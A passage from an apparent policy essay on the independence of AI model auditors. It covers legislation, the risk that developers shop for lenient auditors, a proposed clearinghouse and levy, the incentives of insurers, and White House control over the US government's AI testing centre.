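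Earlier versions of the bill went much further. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, and the original version closely resembled Fathom's proposal. The attorney general would have chosen the organisations for renewable three-year terms and written conflict-of-interest rules for them. Courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. A later version, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it, would have created a commission to set standards for auditors and suspend bad ones. That version also depended on the passage of AB 1405, a separate bill on registering AI auditors. The summary of the final law does not include the court presumption, the commission or the link to AB 1405.

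Removing the legal benefit gives developers less reason to look for a lenient auditor, because the certificate would no longer help them in court. It also gives them less reason to seek a certificate at all. Whether they still do will depend largely on whether customers, insurers or other states start to demand one.

### The credit rating objection

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, expects developers to reward the most lenient auditor. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares verification organisations with credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans and paid an agency to rate each package's safety. If an analyst refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, but they gave top ratings to packages that did not deserve them.

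Scholl argues that the agencies behaved rationally. A strict agency would have lost customers immediately, while any penalty for leniency was about a decade away and too small to threaten the firm. He notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. Governments can be reluctant to put a large auditor out of business because so few would remain. The same could happen in AI, where revoking one organisation's licence might leave some developers with nobody to audit them.

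Buyers don't necessarily correct this. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet a strict fire code because they would lose money in a fire. But a company that buys access to an AI model may prefer one whose auditor asked for few restrictions, since most of the harm from a biological weapon would fall on other people. Competition could favour careful auditors if buyers bore most of the losses from a bad audit, but buyers seem unlikely to bear most of the losses from the catastrophic risks that Illinois wants developers to manage.

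Scholl's article argues by analogy with credit ratings and doesn't study AI auditors. The analogy is still good, because AI certification would share the features that did the damage in credit ratings. The audited party picks the auditor, and mistakes may stay hidden for years. Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies' ratings also gives some direct support to Scholl's account of credit ratings.

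Developers could benefit from shopping around even if every auditor were honest and equally strict. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each auditor has an 80% chance of finding and reporting it, independently of the others. A developer that commissions several audits and chooses which one to publish can publish a clean report unless every auditor catches the fault.

| Audits the developer can commission | Chance of at least one clean report on the faulty model |
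|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |

With *n* audits, the chance is 1 − 0.8^*n*. Real auditors would make some of the same mistakes, so the chance would rise more slowly. The reader is misled because the developer chose which report to show, even though nobody in this example is lenient or dishonest. A simple safeguard would be a public register in which auditors record every audit when it begins, so that readers could ask about any whose reports were not published.

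### Pooled money and assigned auditors

A more direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing or paying their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opted in, use the money to pay for audits, and choose the auditor for each one. The reforms that worked in Gujarat included both central payment and central assignment of auditors.

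Money shouldn't be a serious obstacle. A 0.1% levy on a company with revenue of $500 million, which would be the minimum for Illinois to count a developer as large, would raise $500,000. That is enough for a level 1 audit, on Brundage and colleagues' estimates. A 1% levy would raise $5 million, which could cover a year of auditing at the higher levels if they became feasible. Bigger developers would pay more than their own audits cost, and the clearinghouse could spend the difference on back-checks or training new auditors.

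Illinois law already allows the state to divide the cost of administering its Act proportionally among the large developers. The state could amend the law to collect the money to pay auditors in the same way, and then assign the auditors itself.

Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the reason to have competing auditors. In a pure lottery, auditors get the same amount of work however good they are, so they have little incentive to invent better tests. But a clearinghouse could give more work or higher pay to the auditors who perform best, as the Gujarat trial did with its accuracy bonus, so that auditors compete to please the clearinghouse rather than the developer. Where no agreed measurement exists, it could reward auditors for finding deliberately planted faults.

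A more serious weakness of an opt-in system is that developers can usually leave it. A developer that leaves after a harsh report has in effect dismissed its auditor. The clearinghouse might hesitate to assign a strict auditor to its biggest contributor, since there are only a handful of large developers and losing one could remove a large part of the budget. Compulsory membership would solve this problem, but only a legislature could impose it.

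Insurers could choose and pay the auditor instead. Brundage and colleagues consider them natural employers of auditors because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. (Two of the paper's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, so they have some stake in this conclusion.) The argument is persuasive for ordinary losses, such as a model deleting a customer's files.

Insurers have a weaker incentive to prevent catastrophes. Suppose a policy pays out at most $1 billion and a disaster does $100 billion of damage. The insurer bears only 1% of the loss. It would pay the same amount for a disaster a hundredth of the size, so it has little more reason to prevent the larger one. Insurers may also refuse to cover the largest AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to resolve insurers' requests for permission to exclude these risks. An insurer also has no obvious reason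 to publish what it learns, because a detailed risk assessment would help its competitors.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including the 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. It concludes that private auditors should do the technical work, with a federal body overseeing them. But a president who could dismiss the heads of the clearinghouse could influence which auditors it accredited and where it sent them, so auditors might fear losing assignments instead of clients.

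### The government's own testing centre

The United States already has a public body that tests AI models without charging developers. President Biden created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

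Its duties could conflict even before the latest change of name. The department told it to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also to be the industry's main contact in the government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. If the centre found a serious danger in an American model, it could give foreign governments a reason to restrict that model. The centre also tests models under voluntary agreements, so it needs developers to cooperate even though they do not pay it.

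In 2026, the centre stopped publishing reports on models. According to unnamed sources cited in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop while the government implemented a new executive order. The officials also had it take down an announcement of work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and ABC News described the halt as still in place in November.

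Some results might help an attacker, which would justify redacting the dangerous details. The centre could have done that case by case, but the order covered its assessments of models in general. The tests may still do some good in private if officials use them to make a developer fix a fault. But the chance that a finding in these reports survives to publication (*s*) has fallen to zero, however good the tests are.

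The White House can also remove the centre's leaders. In April, it asked a new director to resign days after he started. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with that company. The usual remedy for any legitimate concern about his past job would have been to keep him away from Anthropic's models rather than dismiss him. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as its acting director.

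The centre's staff have meanwhile moved closer to the president's advisers. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

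Informal reporting is harder to check than a formal transfer. Congress can read and object to a law or order that changes who supervises an agency, but if an adviser phones a tester to suggest different wording, there may be no record. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could change or play down findings to suit the industry. None of the reports shows that it has changed a finding. Some people think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

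The American centre could use the money, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's funding at £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100. At their estimated price for a level 2 audit, the American centre's whole budget would pay for at most ten a year, leaving nothing for research or equipment. The British institute has also published more about its methods and findings than most government testers. A larger budget makes testing easier, though ministers can later reduce it.

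### Dividing the powers

The table shows who would hold each of the five powers. The entries for licensed auditors and the clearinghouse follow the proposals, but a law could arrange some details differently.

| Arrangement | Chooses | Pays | Sets scope | Controls publication | Can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary assessment | Developer | Donors or developer | Both, by contract | Varies by contract | Developer, by ending access |
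| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer | Legislature | Developer redacts, within a deadline | Developer, probably between audits |
| Licensed auditor | Developer, from a list | Developer | Government sets goals, auditor sets tests | Depends on the licence | Developer by switching; government by revoking the licence |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Common fund | Clearinghouse, at least through its standards | Needs a separate rule | Clearinghouse; developer by opting out |
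| Government centre | Government | Taxpayers | Government, with developers' cooperation | White House, at present | White House |

The government centre is free of most of the pressures that a developer can put on a private auditor, but the White House can appoint and dismiss its leaders and stop its reports. A president cannot dismiss the staff of a private evaluator such as METR, but a developer can deny them access.

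A legislature could divide the powers over auditors so that neither a developer nor a president held all of them. It could fix the levy by law for several years, let a clearinghouse assign auditors, give auditors the right to publish with narrow redactions, and allow dismissal only for a proven breach of duty. Each of these rules is open to attack, as the removal of the inspectors general showed. But someone who wanted to silence an auditor would have to break several rules rather than one, and would probably attract more attention.

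Two auditors who depend on different people would also help. Suppose each has a 70% chance of finding a fault, independently of the other, and pressure suppresses half of the faults each finds. One auditor alone would then expose 35% of faults. Two would expose about 46% if the same party pressured both and suppressed the same faults, or about 58% if they answered to different parties that wanted to hide different things.

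The benefit shrinks when the government and the developer want the same thing. The president's AI advisers have warned that an overzealous testing process could slow the release of new models and hold back innovation. A developer with a model ready to sell would probably agree, so a government auditor and a company-paid one could both face pressure to keep quiet about the same fault.
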